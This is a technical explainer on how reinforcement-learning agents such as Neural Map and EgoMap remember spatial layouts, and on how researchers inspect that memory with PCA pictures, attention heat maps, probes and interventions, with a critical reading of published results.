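# Inspecting the learned spatial memory of reinforcement-learning agents

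## How agents remember places, and four ways to inspect the memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time-step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the neural network that picks the action, to increase the total reward over an episode. Nobody tells the agent what the things in its view are or which action was right.

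Many reinforcement-learning agents move around in mazes, houses or video games and see only what is in front of them. To do well, they have to remember places they can no longer see. An agent's spatial memory is the part of its internal state that holds information about where things are. It consists of numbers that training shaped to earn reward, not to be readable by people. Researchers try to interpret these numbers partly to find out whether an agent navigates using a record of the layout or a simpler rule, such as following the left-hand wall.

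### An item that has to wait

*Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) presents Ordered k-item, a task that clearly requires memory. The agent moves through a maze in ViZDoom, a research simulator based on the video game Doom, and must collect k items in a fixed order. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each correct item and a penalty of 0.0001 for each time-step. Collecting a wrong item brings a penalty of 0.25 and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 2,100 time-steps.

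Suppose there are six items, and early in an episode the agent rounds a corner and sees a blue sphere that comes fourth in the order. Touching it now would end the episode. The agent should steer around it, find items one to three, and then walk straight back. But by the time it has item three, the sphere is several corridors away and the agent sees only a blank wall.

This is partial observability. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call a system partially observable if its observations carry only part of the information about the underlying state. The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and its defining trouble is that the latest observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ predict the next observation and reward less well than the whole history does:

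$$P(\text{what comes next} \mid o_t, a_t) \neq P(\text{what comes next} \mid \text{whole history}).$$

The agent can't tell which turning the sphere is behind from the blank wall alone, but it can work out the location from the episode's full history, which includes that early glimpse. This history grows with every step, so agents usually condense it with a memory function, $m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$, which updates a fixed-size memory from the newest observation and action.

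The agent could not simply learn the sphere's location during training, because Beeching and colleagues trained it on 256 mazes and tested it on 64 others with different walls and item positions. The network's weights can hold what carries over between mazes, such as the order of the items and what a blue sphere looks like, but the agent has to get the location from the present episode. Their agent, which had an ordinary recurrent memory, scored 0.93 on unseen mazes with two items, 0.86 with four, 0.52 with six and 0.08 with eight. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with memory, since more items also mean more exploring and more chances to touch the wrong one.

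An agent must also update its memory, not just retain it. Once the agent picks up item three, any record of that item lying in the east corridor is out of date. For this reason, *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a memory's capacity from its adaptivity, and it reports that current designs are limited in how well they update what they hold.

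### Flat memory and map memory

The usual memory is flat: a single vector of numbers $h_t$, with no arrangement that corresponds to space. Two standard designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both use gates, learned switches that control how much of the old content survives each step. In the GRU the update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat{h}_t,$$

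where $\hat{h}_t$ is a candidate computed from the new observation and the old state, $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 for each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near 0 keeps the old number. It has to be very near 0 to last: at 0.01 per step, about 37 per cent of the original value is left after 100 steps; at 0.001, about 90 per cent.

In a flat memory, the order of the entries is arbitrary. The sphere's position may be spread across dozens of entries that also encode the agent's speed and the number of items collected. Beeching and colleagues plotted the flat memory of an agent in another of their tasks, where a coloured object at the centre determines which items are worth taking. The values changed sharply at step 21, when that object first came into view. The plot shows when the memory changed, but not what the new values encode.

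A map memory is a grid in which each cell stands for a place and holds a feature vector. The whole memory is a block of $C \times H \times W$ numbers, with $C$ features for each of $H \times W$ cells. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017) designed one for reinforcement-learning agents in *Neural Map*. Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) built the EgoMap agent, which writes what it sees into the cell for the object's location, so it would record the blue sphere in the cell where the sphere stands.

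In a map memory, the designers fix which cell stands for which place, and training determines only which features go into each cell. So a patch in the right spot of the grid is largely evidence that the writing rule works as programmed.

Both kinds of memory also need a frame of reference. An egocentric frame describes things relative to the agent's own position and heading. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example "the book is on my left". An allocentric frame is fixed to the world. Suppose the agent faces north, with the sphere six cells ahead, and then turns to face east. In an egocentric memory, the sphere moves from six cells ahead to six cells to the left, and the position of everything else changes too. An allocentric memory stays the same, but the agent has to know its own position and heading to turn "north" into "go left".

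The better frame seems to depend on the task. *End-to-End Egospheric Spatial Memory* (2021) favours egocentric storage for robots because it ties the memory's layout to the agent's pose, which suits choosing actions. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026) found that, for a drone navigating over cities, coding map cells allocentrically rather than egocentrically cut navigation error by 8.91 metres and raised the success rate by 4.41 percentage points; in another configuration, success rose by 2.08 points. Flat memories are at a disadvantage here because a GRU has no built-in operation for rotating a scene when the agent turns. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) modifies the LSTM and GRU to learn such transformations from a stream of egocentric views.

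### The attention read

A stored map does nothing until some part of the network reads it. A global read passes the entire map through a network that summarises it in one vector. An attention read is more like a lookup: it scores every cell against a query and returns a weighted average. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov define it in four steps. With the cells numbered $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and $v_i$ for the features in cell $i$, the steps are:

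$$q = W[s, r]$$

$$a_i = q \cdot v_i$$

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

A learned matrix $W$ maps the current view's features $s$ and the global read $r$ to a query $q$. Each cell's score $a_i$ is the inner product of $q$ and the cell's features $v_i$. The softmax in the third line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The last line averages the cells' features using these weights.

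Suppose a map has four cells with two features each, where the first feature means "blue sphere" and the second means "wall" (trained features are rarely so tidy). The cells hold (2, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and the query is (1, 0), which matches blue spheres. The scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the exponentials sum to 10.39, and the weights are about 0.71 for the sphere's cell and 0.10 for each of the others. The returned vector is roughly (1.42, 0.29), which is mostly sphere with a little wall.

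A person who sees these weights laid out on the grid can point to the sphere, but the policy receives only the weighted average, which has no coordinates. Unless the features themselves encode position, the returned vector can indicate only that a sphere is somewhere on the map. The sphere's share of that vector also depends on the size of the map. On a grid of 24 by 24 cells, with one score of 2 and 575 scores of 0, the sphere's cell gets a weight of about 0.013, so almost 99 per cent of the returned vector's weight comes from other cells. The sphere's weight is still about seven times that of any other cell, so a picture that scales its colours to the brightest cell shows the same lone spot.

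The formula also works without a grid. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, apply the same kind of lookup to a list of stored entries, such as one for each past observation.

### Four methods of inspection

**The PCA picture** shows a map memory at one time-step as a colour image. Each cell holds a vector of perhaps 16 numbers, but a screen can show only three, so principal component analysis finds the three directions $u_1, u_2, u_3$ along which the cells' vectors vary most. For a cell with vector $v$, the three numbers $u_k \cdot (v - \bar{v})$ become its red, green and blue values, where $\bar{v}$ is the average over the cells. Cells with similar colours are similar along those three directions, but the colours have no meaning of their own. A feature that varies little between cells does not show up in the picture, even if the policy depends on it heavily. The technique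 is much older than map memories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used it to follow the state of a small recurrent network through a sentence. A flat memory gives only one point per time-step, so the result is a path rather than a map.

An **attention heat map** shows where the query matched in one lookup. It is a picture of the grid in which cells with higher attention weights $\alpha_i$ are brighter. The method requires an agent with an attention read, but it needs no labels or further training, which explains much of its popularity.

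A **probe** is a small model that researchers train on a frozen agent's memory to predict some fact. The simplest is linear, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the memory and $g$ converts the raw result into a prediction. For the blue sphere, a researcher would record the memory over a few hundred episodes, take the sphere's true position from the simulator, train the probe on most of the episodes and test it on the rest. The probe predicts the sphere's position, and the test measures how often it is right. To give that accuracy a baseline, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task in which the probe learns random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and a low value means the probe may be accurate because of its own flexibility.

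In the remaining method, **intervention**, researchers deliberately alter a running agent's memory or attention and measure how its behaviour changes. *μVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy, trained by imitation instead of reward, that must remember the colour of a cube after the cube disappears. Replacing its memory with random noise at every step cut its success from 0.94 to 0.09. This crude alteration shows that the policy depends on its memory, but not which information in the memory mattered. Locking the memory to its first value, from a moment when the cube was in view, left success at 0.36, a hint that the memory already held some information about the colour.

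Finer alterations can be more informative. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took the memory a navigation agent had settled into and inserted it at the start of a new run, which cut the typical time to converge from around 250 steps to 50. Randomising only the dimensions of the inserted memory that a correlation analysis had identified returned the time to around 250 steps. An ablation, which removes a component or an input, counts as an intervention when researchers do it to a trained agent. Removing the component before training instead tests how well an agent can learn without it.

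### Stored, decodable, retrieved, used

"The agent remembers where the sphere is" can mean four things:

1. The position is *stored*: if the sphere had been elsewhere, the memory would now be different in a way that depends on where.
2. It is *decodable*: a probe of some stated kind predicts the position from the memory in fresh episodes.
3. It is *retrieved*: a read brings the position out of the memory and passes it to the policy.
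4. It is *used*: the agent's actions depend on it, so that a different position in memory would send the agent somewhere else.

People readily infer each from the one before, but each inference can fail. A flat memory might store the sphere's position in a code that changes with the agent's heading. A linear probe could then score no better than guessing even though the memory contains the position, which is why Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that a low probe score cannot support.

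The sphere's features may also be stored in their cell, where a probe can decode them, while the agent's query matches walls and the attention weight goes to the walls. The attention read then fails to retrieve the features, but they can still reach the policy through the global read, which takes in the whole map and doesn't appear on the heat map. In an agent with only a flat memory, decodable information is almost always retrieved, because the entire vector goes to the policy at every step. The main uncertainty there is whether the policy uses it.

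Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found agents that failed a task even though probes could recover the information they needed from their memories. The agents see an object near the start of a corridor and must turn the matching way at a junction much later. Without an added bonus for exploring, all ten GRU agents and all ten LSTM agents did no better than chance. Yet linear probes could recover the object from their memories, scoring 0.928 for the GRU and 0.876 for the LSTM on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the bonus, all twenty agents learned the task, but the probe scores rose by only 0.05 and 0.09. The researchers probed only two agents per set-up, so the exact figures are rough. A further check casts more doubt on the probes, because the memories of untrained networks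 scored between 0.94 and 1.00. An untrained recurrent network retains traces of its inputs for a while, and a probe can detect them.

The hardest gap to see is between retrieving a memory and using it. Just after the agent collects item three, the attention heat map might light up at the sphere's cell even though the later layers of the policy don't use the retrieved information. The agent could then come across the sphere on its usual loop through the corridors and collect it, which would look on screen just like going back from memory. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by moving the sphere's features to a cell at the other end of the maze and watching which way the agent sets off.

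An agent must store any information it uses, but a particular probe may be unable to decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects, copying pieces of its internal state from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the state at a single object's location flipped the count from 1 to 2, although probes there could recover the count only poorly. In the final layers, probes at those locations were over 90 per cent accurate, but copying the state had no effect. An intervention with no effect also does not prove that the agent makes no use of the information. If the sphere's position is stored in both the map and a flat memory alongside it, wiping either one may leave the agent's route unchanged.

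### Affordances

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word affordance in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal. For an artificial agent, affordances are the actions a place or object allows, such as passing through it or collecting it. Beeching and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no affordance labels. In Ordered k-item, the agent has to learn what each item is good for from reward alone.

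The blue sphere shows why an affordance is harder than a position to read from a picture. Before the agent has item three, touching the sphere gives a reward of −0.25 and ends the episode. Afterwards, touching it gives a reward of 0.5. The sphere's colour and position stay the same throughout, so the difference comes from the agent's progress.

A researcher can also check a remembered position by laying the simulator's floor plan over the memory and seeing whether the patch is where the sphere is. The floor plan doesn't show whether the agent may collect the sphere yet. If the sphere's cell is purple in a PCA picture, purple could represent blue things, round things, fourth items or things to avoid at present, and that one picture can't show which. Telling these apart requires comparing the cell at moments when different descriptions apply, such as just before and just after the agent collects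 item three.

Even then the cell may not change, and the agent may still treat the sphere correctly. The map could hold only "blue sphere here", a flat memory could hold "three items collected", and the policy could combine them when it picks an action. No picture of the map would then show the affordance, because the map doesn't contain it. A probe given both memories might predict which items are collectable even if a probe given only the map fails. A more direct test would be to change the count in the flat memory, leave the map unchanged, and see whether the agent approaches a sphere it had been avoiding.

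## Neural Map: a memory written where the agent stands

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov built the Neural Map for agents that have to learn from reward alone what to remember. Their main test was Goal-Search, a two-dimensional maze game. The agent starts at the top of a random maze, near a coloured tile called the indicator. A red goal and a teal goal are placed at random in the maze. The indicator is blue if teal is the right goal and green if red is. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching the right goal and a negative reward for reaching the wrong one.

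In slides on the design, Parisotto explains why this task is hard to learn with a memory that the agent can write to freely. The agent has to store the colour at the start, avoid overwriting it during the search, and then find and enter the right goal. If it fails at any of these, it learns very little from the episode. A memory network avoids the problem by storing the last M observations, so the agent only has to learn how to retrieve them. But its designers have to choose M in advance, and the indicator drops out of memory M steps after the agent last saw it.

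In the Neural Map, the agent still learns what to write to its map memory, but at each time-step it can change only the cell for the place where it is standing.

### One time-step, from reading to writing

For Goal-Search, the map $M_t$ has 15 by 15 cells with 32 features, or channels, in each. That makes 7,200 numbers. The simulator gives the agent's position $(x_t, y_t)$, and a fixed rule converts this position into a cell. The network then goes through five steps:

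1. The global read passes the whole map through a small convolutional network, which slides 3-by-3 filters over the grid, and produces a summary vector $r_t$ of 32 numbers.
2. The context read, which is Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's name for the attention read, uses the current view $s_t$ and the summary $r_t$ to look up a vector $c_t$ in the map.
3. The local write computes a new vector for the agent's own cell from the view, both reads and the cell's old content:

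$$w_{t+1} = f([s_t, r_t, c_t, M_t^{(x_t, y_t)}])$$

4. The update puts this vector in the agent's cell and copies every other cell unchanged:

$$M_{t+1}^{(a,b)} = \begin{cases} w_{t+1} & \text{if } (a,b) = (x_t, y_t) \\ M_t^{(a,b)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. The policy chooses an action from $r_t$, $c_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ together.

In the plain version, the new vector replaces the old one. The gated version applies the GRU's update to the single cell, blending old and candidate values. When the gate is near 0, the agent can walk back through a cell without changing its contents.

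Preserving information with a gate is much easier here than in a flat memory, where every value can degrade at every step and small losses add up. A cell in the Neural Map can degrade only while the agent stands in it. If the agent passes through once and spends the next 100 steps elsewhere, the cell's content doesn't change during those steps.

### What the success rates show

The Goal-Search agent sees a strip 15 cells long and 3 cells wide in front of it, and walls block its view. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained their agents on random mazes from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 cells and tested them on 1,000 held-out mazes, 572 with sides of 7 to 11 cells and 428 with sides of 13 to 15. They compared the Neural Map with an LSTM agent and with a memory network that stored the last 32 observations. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps.

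Parisotto and Salakhutdinov published a revised version in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The revision changes the comparison considerably. The table shows the percentage of held-out mazes in which each agent found the right goal, as reported in each version.

| Agent | 2017, all mazes | 2017, large mazes | 2018, all mazes | 2018, large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38.8 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 29.6 |
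| LSTM | 57.4 | 47.5 | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Memory network, 32 observations | 83.4 | 69.7 | 87.4 | 74.6 |
| Neural Map | 91.7 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Gated Neural Map | 96.4 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

In the 2017 version, the LSTM scored 57.4 per cent, little better than an agent that ignored the indicator and walked into the first goal it met, which would be right about half the time. A year later the LSTM scored 91.4 per cent, only 0.3 points below the plain Neural Map, and in the smaller mazes it was ahead, with 96.3 per cent against 93.5. The gated Neural Map kept a clear lead, mostly in the large mazes.

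So a flat memory can do well at Goal-Search, probably because the agent has to remember one of two colours and never has to return to the indicator. Remembering which corridors it has already searched would also help, which may be why the gated map still leads in large mazes. But fine spatial detail seems to matter little. In the 2018 version, a gated Neural Map with only 8 by 8 cells, each covering several maze positions, scored 97.3 per cent, slightly better than the 15-by-15 map.

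Other tasks depend more on location. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov's 2018 version adds several in Doom, including Minotaur, in which the agent has to reach a goal and then return to where it started. In mazes of size 5, an agent with a Neural Map succeeded in 92.2 per cent of episodes, against 71.5 per cent for an LSTM alone. In mazes of size 8, both succeeded in about 30 per cent. In another task, Repeating, the agent gains a point each time it reaches the right goal and loses one each time it reaches the wrong one. The Neural Map agent averaged 17.4 points in the smallest mazes and 12.3 in the largest, while the LSTM averaged 7.26 and 4.98. An agent that remembers the goal's location can score repeatedly, so these results are better evidence of a useful spatial memory than the Goal-Search scores, although they don't show what the cells contain.

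The Doom agents also have a second memory, an LSTM. In their first Doom experiments, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov used a map of 9 by 9 cells, and agents with only this map often got stuck facing a wall. They would start turning one way, forget which way, and turn back. Adding an LSTM fixed this, and the combined agent found the right goal in 66.6 per cent of episodes in six unseen mazes, against 52.4 per cent for an LSTM alone and 60.3 per cent for a memory network. But the LSTM can hold the indicator's colour as well as the direction of a turn, so inspecting the combined agent's map covers only part of its memory.

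### The heat-map figure

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov ran the Goal-Search agent through an example maze and drew the attention heat map at a few moments to see what the Neural Map had learned to do. The indicator in this maze is blue, so the teal goal is the right one. The attention weight on the cell from which the agent had seen the indicator is faint when the agent comes across the red goal and strong when it first sees the teal goal. They conclude that the agent is using the context read to keep track of a landmark it saw earlier.

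The brightness may differ because the agent is checking for a match. Seeing the teal goal could produce a query for "blue indicator", which fits the stored features well. Seeing the red goal could produce a query for "green indicator", which fits them only partly because the stored indicator is blue. The scores wouldn't have to differ by much. If the other 224 cells all score 0, a score of 5.4 gives the indicator's cell half of the total weight, while a score of 2 gives it about 3 per cent.

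If this is right, a green indicator in the same maze should produce the opposite pattern, with a bright cell at the red goal and a faint one at the teal goal. The figure doesn't show such an episode, so this interpretation is a guess that fits two observations.

The figure is reasonable evidence that the agent retrieves what it stored about the indicator. Out of 225 cells, the lookup favours the one that the agent wrote when it saw the indicator, and it does so when the indicator's colour matters. But the indicator stands at a fixed position near the start of every maze, so the agent could instead be looking up features that describe the start. Comparing many episodes with both indicator colours would help to separate these possibilities, but Parisotto and Salakhutdinov show only a few moments from one episode.

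It is harder to tell whether the agent *uses* what it retrieves, because the colour can also reach the policy in other ways. One is the global read. Another is through copies in other cells. Each local write takes both reads as input, so the network could write "the indicator was blue" into every cell the agent passes through. By the time the agent reached the teal goal, the bright cell would be only one of dozens along its route that stored the colour. The heat map would not show either of these paths to the policy.

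To test this, a researcher could run the agent with a green indicator, save the vector from the indicator's cell, and insert it into the same cell during a run with a blue indicator, just before the teal goal comes into view. If the agent then turned away from the teal goal, the content of that cell would be controlling its choice. If it still entered the goal, the researcher could replace the colour in the other cells too, or make the attention weights equal everywhere, to find out how the information reaches the agent's choice. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov report no test of this kind, so their claim about what the agent is doing rests on the heat map alone.

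The same question is harder to answer for the combined agents in Doom, because the 2018 design forms the query from the LSTM's state, which may already encode the colour before the lookup.

### Viewpoints and object positions

The bright cell in the figure marks where the agent stood when it saw the indicator. The indicator may be in a different cell. In Goal-Search this hardly matters, because the agent starts near the indicator. For other objects it can matter a lot, since the agent can see 15 cells ahead and the map is 15 cells wide.

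Suppose the agent enters a long corridor with the teal goal at the far end. It first sees the goal from ten cells away, walks until it is three cells away, and then turns off into a side passage. At each of those eight cells, the local write could have stored "teal goal ahead". The goal's own cell contains nothing about the goal, because the agent has never stood there. If the agent later queries its map for the teal goal, the heat map could show a bright line along the corridor that stops short of the goal. Someone who read each bright cell as an object would count eight goals, none of them at the goal's actual location.

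Beeching and colleagues criticize the Neural Map because an object seen from two directions ends up in two places on the map, which makes it harder to locate. They give this as one of two reasons why their EgoMap agent, which stores features at the objects' own positions, does better. Conversely, if the agent sees two objects at once, the Neural Map has to describe both with a single vector in a single cell, even if they are far apart.

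A record of viewpoints can still be useful. To find the teal goal again, an agent can return to a cell from which it saw the goal and look. But to take a shortcut, it needs the goal's distance and direction from that cell, and the features have to include these explicitly. A probe could test whether they do by predicting the goal's position from the vector in a viewpoint cell.

The write rule can also leave the map out of date. If an agent sees an item from the corridor, then takes another route to collect it, the corridor cell still records the item. The agent can correct that record only by standing in the cell again. Other cells or the global read may give the policy the information that the item is gone, so an outdated cell doesn't mean that the agent is mistaken.

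The agent can't stand inside a wall, so wall cells in the Neural Map's memory never receive a write. A picture of that memory would therefore tend to trace the corridors the agent has walked, even if the network were untrained and wrote meaningless features. To find out what training had added, a researcher would have to compare the features in cells that the agent has visited.

The basic design also needs the simulator to supply the agent's exact position. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov offer an egocentric version that needs only the agent's movement. The agent always writes to the centre of the map. Each time it moves, the whole map shifts the opposite way, and anything that shifts off the edge is lost. A gated egocentric map scored 95.5 per cent on Goal-Search in the 2018 version of the paper. On its heat map, the cell for the indicator moves as the agent walks, even though the agent's memory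 of the indicator hasn't changed.

Later systems store what an agent sees either at the agent's own position or at the object's. *MultiON* (2020), a benchmark in which agents have to find several objects, includes one agent that predicts the category of the nearest object in view and stores it in the cell where the agent is. Another agent in the benchmark stores the category in the object's cell. The same label would therefore mark where the agent saw the object from on the first map, but where the object is on the second. *InsightMap* (2026) deliberately records where each piece of evidence came from by linking earlier camera views to the map locations where the agent captured them.

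*Remember Where You Walk* (2026) extends position-based writing to a legged robot. Its network reads and updates a window of memory cells around the robot's estimated position, whereas the Neural Map writes to a single cell. The network can therefore place an object closer to its actual location, but a changed cell no longer shows exactly where the robot was when it saw something.

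## EgoMap: a memory written where objects stand

When an agent sees a blue sphere down a corridor, Neural Map writes to the cell where the agent is standing, whereas EgoMap writes to the sphere's cell. To do this, EgoMap needs the distance to the sphere, the way the camera projects the world onto an image, and the agent's movement since the last time-step. Beeching and colleagues programmed the geometry into the network, and the simulator supplies exact distances and movements. The agent learns from reward only how to describe what it sees and what to look for in the map.

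### From image patch to map cell

At each time-step the agent receives an image 112 pixels wide and 64 high, along with the depth of each pixel. The perception module, a small convolutional network, converts this into 40 feature vectors of 16 numbers each, one for each of 40 overlapping patches of the image. The rest is geometry. If a patch is centred on column $u$ and shows something at depth $Z$, that thing is a distance $Z$ ahead of the agent and a distance

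$$X = Z \, \frac{u - u_0}{f}$$

to its right, where $u_0$ is the middle column and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For an image of this width, a 90-degree field of view would give a focal length of 56 pixels. A sphere at column 84 and six cells ahead would then be 6 × (84 − 56)/56 = 3 cells to the right, and the agent would write the patch's vector there.

The map is a 24-by-24 grid with 16 features in each cell, or 9,216 numbers in total. It covers the whole maze with some padding. It has no height dimension, so the top and bottom of a wall land in the same cell. When several vectors from one image land in the same cell, the agent averages them.

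The positions are less precise than the formula implies. Going by the sizes of the network's filters, each vector describes a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, and the centres of neighbouring patches are 8 pixels apart, so a small, distant sphere appears in several patches. If the centre of one patch shows the wall behind the sphere, some of the sphere's features can end up in the wall's cell. A blob on the map larger than the sphere may just be a result of this overlap.

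The agent then merges the new features with the old map. Write $\hat{M}_i$ for the old content of cell $i$ and $\tilde{M}_i$ for the new features that land there. The merged content is

$$M'_i = \begin{cases} \hat{M}_i & \text{if nothing new lands in the cell} \\ \tilde{M}_i & \text{if the cell was empty} \\ 0.9\,\hat{M}_i + 0.1\,\tilde{M}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So the old content gets nine times the weight of the new. This smooths out differences between views, but it also makes the map slow to change. After 7 more views of a cell, 48 per cent of its original content remains, and after 22 views, 10 per cent. If the agent collects the sphere and walks on, the sphere's features stay in the map at full strength until the agent looks at that spot again, so a picture of the map would still show the sphere. Once the agent does look, the features fade over the next couple of dozen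 steps.

The 0.9 is a fixed setting, and EgoMap writes every patch in view, so the agent can't choose what to write. The Neural Map's write operation, by contrast, is a trained network that can learn to leave a cell unchanged. Finding the sphere in EgoMap's map is therefore not evidence that the agent learned to treat spheres as worth remembering.

### Why turning blurs a map

The policy needs the positions of objects relative to the agent. The obvious way to provide them is to shift and rotate the whole map each time the agent moves, but this blurs the map a little more with each turn. After a turn of two degrees, for example, the new grid no longer lines up with the old one, so bilinear interpolation fills each new cell with a weighted average of the four nearest old cells.

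Repeated shifts quickly blur the values stored in a map. If a row of cells has a 1 in one cell and 0 in all the others, shifting it by half a cell leaves 0.5 in two cells. A second half-cell shift leaves 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in three cells. After 100 such shifts, the highest value is about 0.08 and the spike has become a hump about 20 cells wide. Half-cell shifts blur the row the most, but smaller shifts also blur it, more slowly.

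Beeching and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial three-channel map, which they rotated by two degrees per step. The features had clearly degraded by step 100 and were barely visible after 180 steps, when the map had made one full turn. Shifting the map repeatedly also degraded it. Their tasks last up to 500 steps. (The limit of 2,100 steps in their description of the tasks probably counts frames of the game, and each action covers four frames.)

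EgoMap addresses this by storing its map in a frame fixed to the world. The agent writes new observations at their world positions and makes a rotated copy only when it needs to read the map. Interpolation still blurs the copy a little, but the agent discards it after reading, so the blur never accumulates. Despite its name, EgoMap has an allocentric memory with an egocentric read. The Neural Map avoids much of the problem by allowing only four headings, because a quarter-turn moves each cell exactly onto another cell and needs no averaging.

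This choice makes the map easier to interpret. If the agent rotated the map at every step, older objects would look fainter and wider than recent ones. An observer could mistake this blur for forgetting or uncertainty about an object's position, when it depended only on how much the agent had turned since recording the object. Blurring would also leave a cell halfway between a sphere and a wall with a mixture of the two that matches nothing in the maze.

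A world-frame map also makes it easier to compare a cell before and after the agent collects an item, because a researcher doesn't have to correct for the agent's turns in between.

### Two reads, and a way to return a position

The agent reads the rotated copy in two ways. For the global read, a convolutional network condenses the whole map into 32 numbers. These and the current image's features go into a GRU with 128 units, which is the agent's flat memory. The attention read compares a query with every cell, as in the Neural Map, and its result goes to the policy without passing through the GRU.

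EgoMap's scores are cosine similarities. They compare only the directions of two vectors, so they always lie between −1 and 1. With an ordinary softmax, this range is too narrow to single out a cell. Even if one of the 576 cells scored 1 and all the others scored −1, that cell would get only about 1.3 per cent of the weight. Beeching and colleagues therefore added a temperature $\beta$, which the network sets anew for each query:

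$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta a_j}}$$

The temperature is always at least 1, and higher values make the attention sharper. If one cell scores 1 and the rest score 0, a temperature of about 6.4 gives that cell half the total weight. The same match can therefore appear on a heat map as a bright point or a faint smudge, depending on the temperature.

The other addition supplies the coordinates that a weighted average of features lacks. EgoMap attaches two fixed numbers to each cell, its $x$ and $y$ positions relative to the agent, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The query ignores them when it scores the cells, but the read averages them with the same weights:

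$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

The policy receives 18 numbers, 16 for the features and two for a position. Suppose the sphere is at (0.6, 0.4) and gets half the weight, while the other half is spread evenly around the agent. That other half averages out to roughly zero, so the read returns about (0.3, 0.2), which is in the right direction but at half the distance. If two matching spheres stand equally far to the agent's left and right, the average is a point midway between them, where there may be nothing.

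When the attention has a sharp peak, though, the policy gets a usable direction to a remembered object. In principle, this improves on the Neural Map's attention read, but removing either the temperature or the coordinates made little difference to the score on the one task where Beeching and colleagues tried it.

### What the map adds to the score

Beeching and colleagues tested EgoMap on four tasks in ViZDoom. Two were versions of Ordered k-item, one with four items and one with six. In Labyrinth, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze. In Find and Return, their version of Minotaur, it starts beside a green totem and gets 0.5 for finding a red one and another 0.5 for going back. All four tasks have the small penalty for each time-step.

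The comparison agents were a recurrent baseline, which has only the GRU, and a Neural Map agent. Every agent trained for 1.2 billion steps. The table gives average scores on unseen mazes, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Agent | 4 items | 6 items | Find and Return | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −0.206 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.086 |
| Recurrent baseline | 2.266 ± 0.035 | 2.545 ± 0.226 | 0.633 ± 0.027 | 0.694 ± 0.009 |
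| Neural Map | 2.223 ± 0.040 | 2.465 ± 0.034 | 0.723 ± 0.026 | 0.706 ± 0.018 |
| EgoMap | 2.291 ± 0.021 | 2.801 ± 0.048 | 0.848 ± 0.017 | 0.732 ± 0.016 |
| Upper bound | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

EgoMap has the highest score in every column, but its lead varies. With four items, it beats the baseline by 0.025, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Its lead is also small in Labyrinth, where the agent never has to go back to anything. In Find and Return, EgoMap closes more than half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Beeching and colleagues suggest that this is because the task always requires the agent to remember where it started, and because the totems are larger than the items in the other tasks and so take up more of the map.

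The six-item result is harder to judge because EgoMap leads the baseline by 0.256, and the baseline's own runs differed from one another by almost as much. EgoMap's lead over the Neural Map is larger and more consistent.

The comparison was fair in some important ways. Beeching and colleagues gave the baseline measurements of its own movement, as EgoMap had, and tuned the training settings on the baseline before reusing them for the other agents. But EgoMap took eight days to train, against 36 hours for the baseline on the same hardware. The baseline could have had about five times as much experience in that time, and we can't tell from these scores whether the extra training would have closed the gap.

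*MultiON* later adapted EgoMap to scans of real houses, where the agent has to find one, two or three coloured cylinders in a given order. The adapted agent succeeded in 69, 46 and 26 per cent of episodes, against 62, 24 and 10 per cent for an agent with only a GRU, so the map helped more when the agent had more to remember. But an otherwise similar map agent with no attention read scored 70, 45 and 27 per cent, so the global read seems to have been enough in these houses.

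Marza, Matignon and colleagues (2021), in *Teaching Agents how to Map*, then showed that a flat memory can perform much better than these comparisons suggest. During training, they had agents also predict whether they had already seen the current target and, if so, its direction and distance. With three objects, this raised the success rate of an agent without a map from 16.7 to 43.0 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for an agent that had a map but learned from reward alone. When both agents had the extra training, the one with the map still did better. The weak scores of flat memories therefore seem to come partly from the difficulty of learning from reward alone, and less from a limit on what a flat memory can hold.

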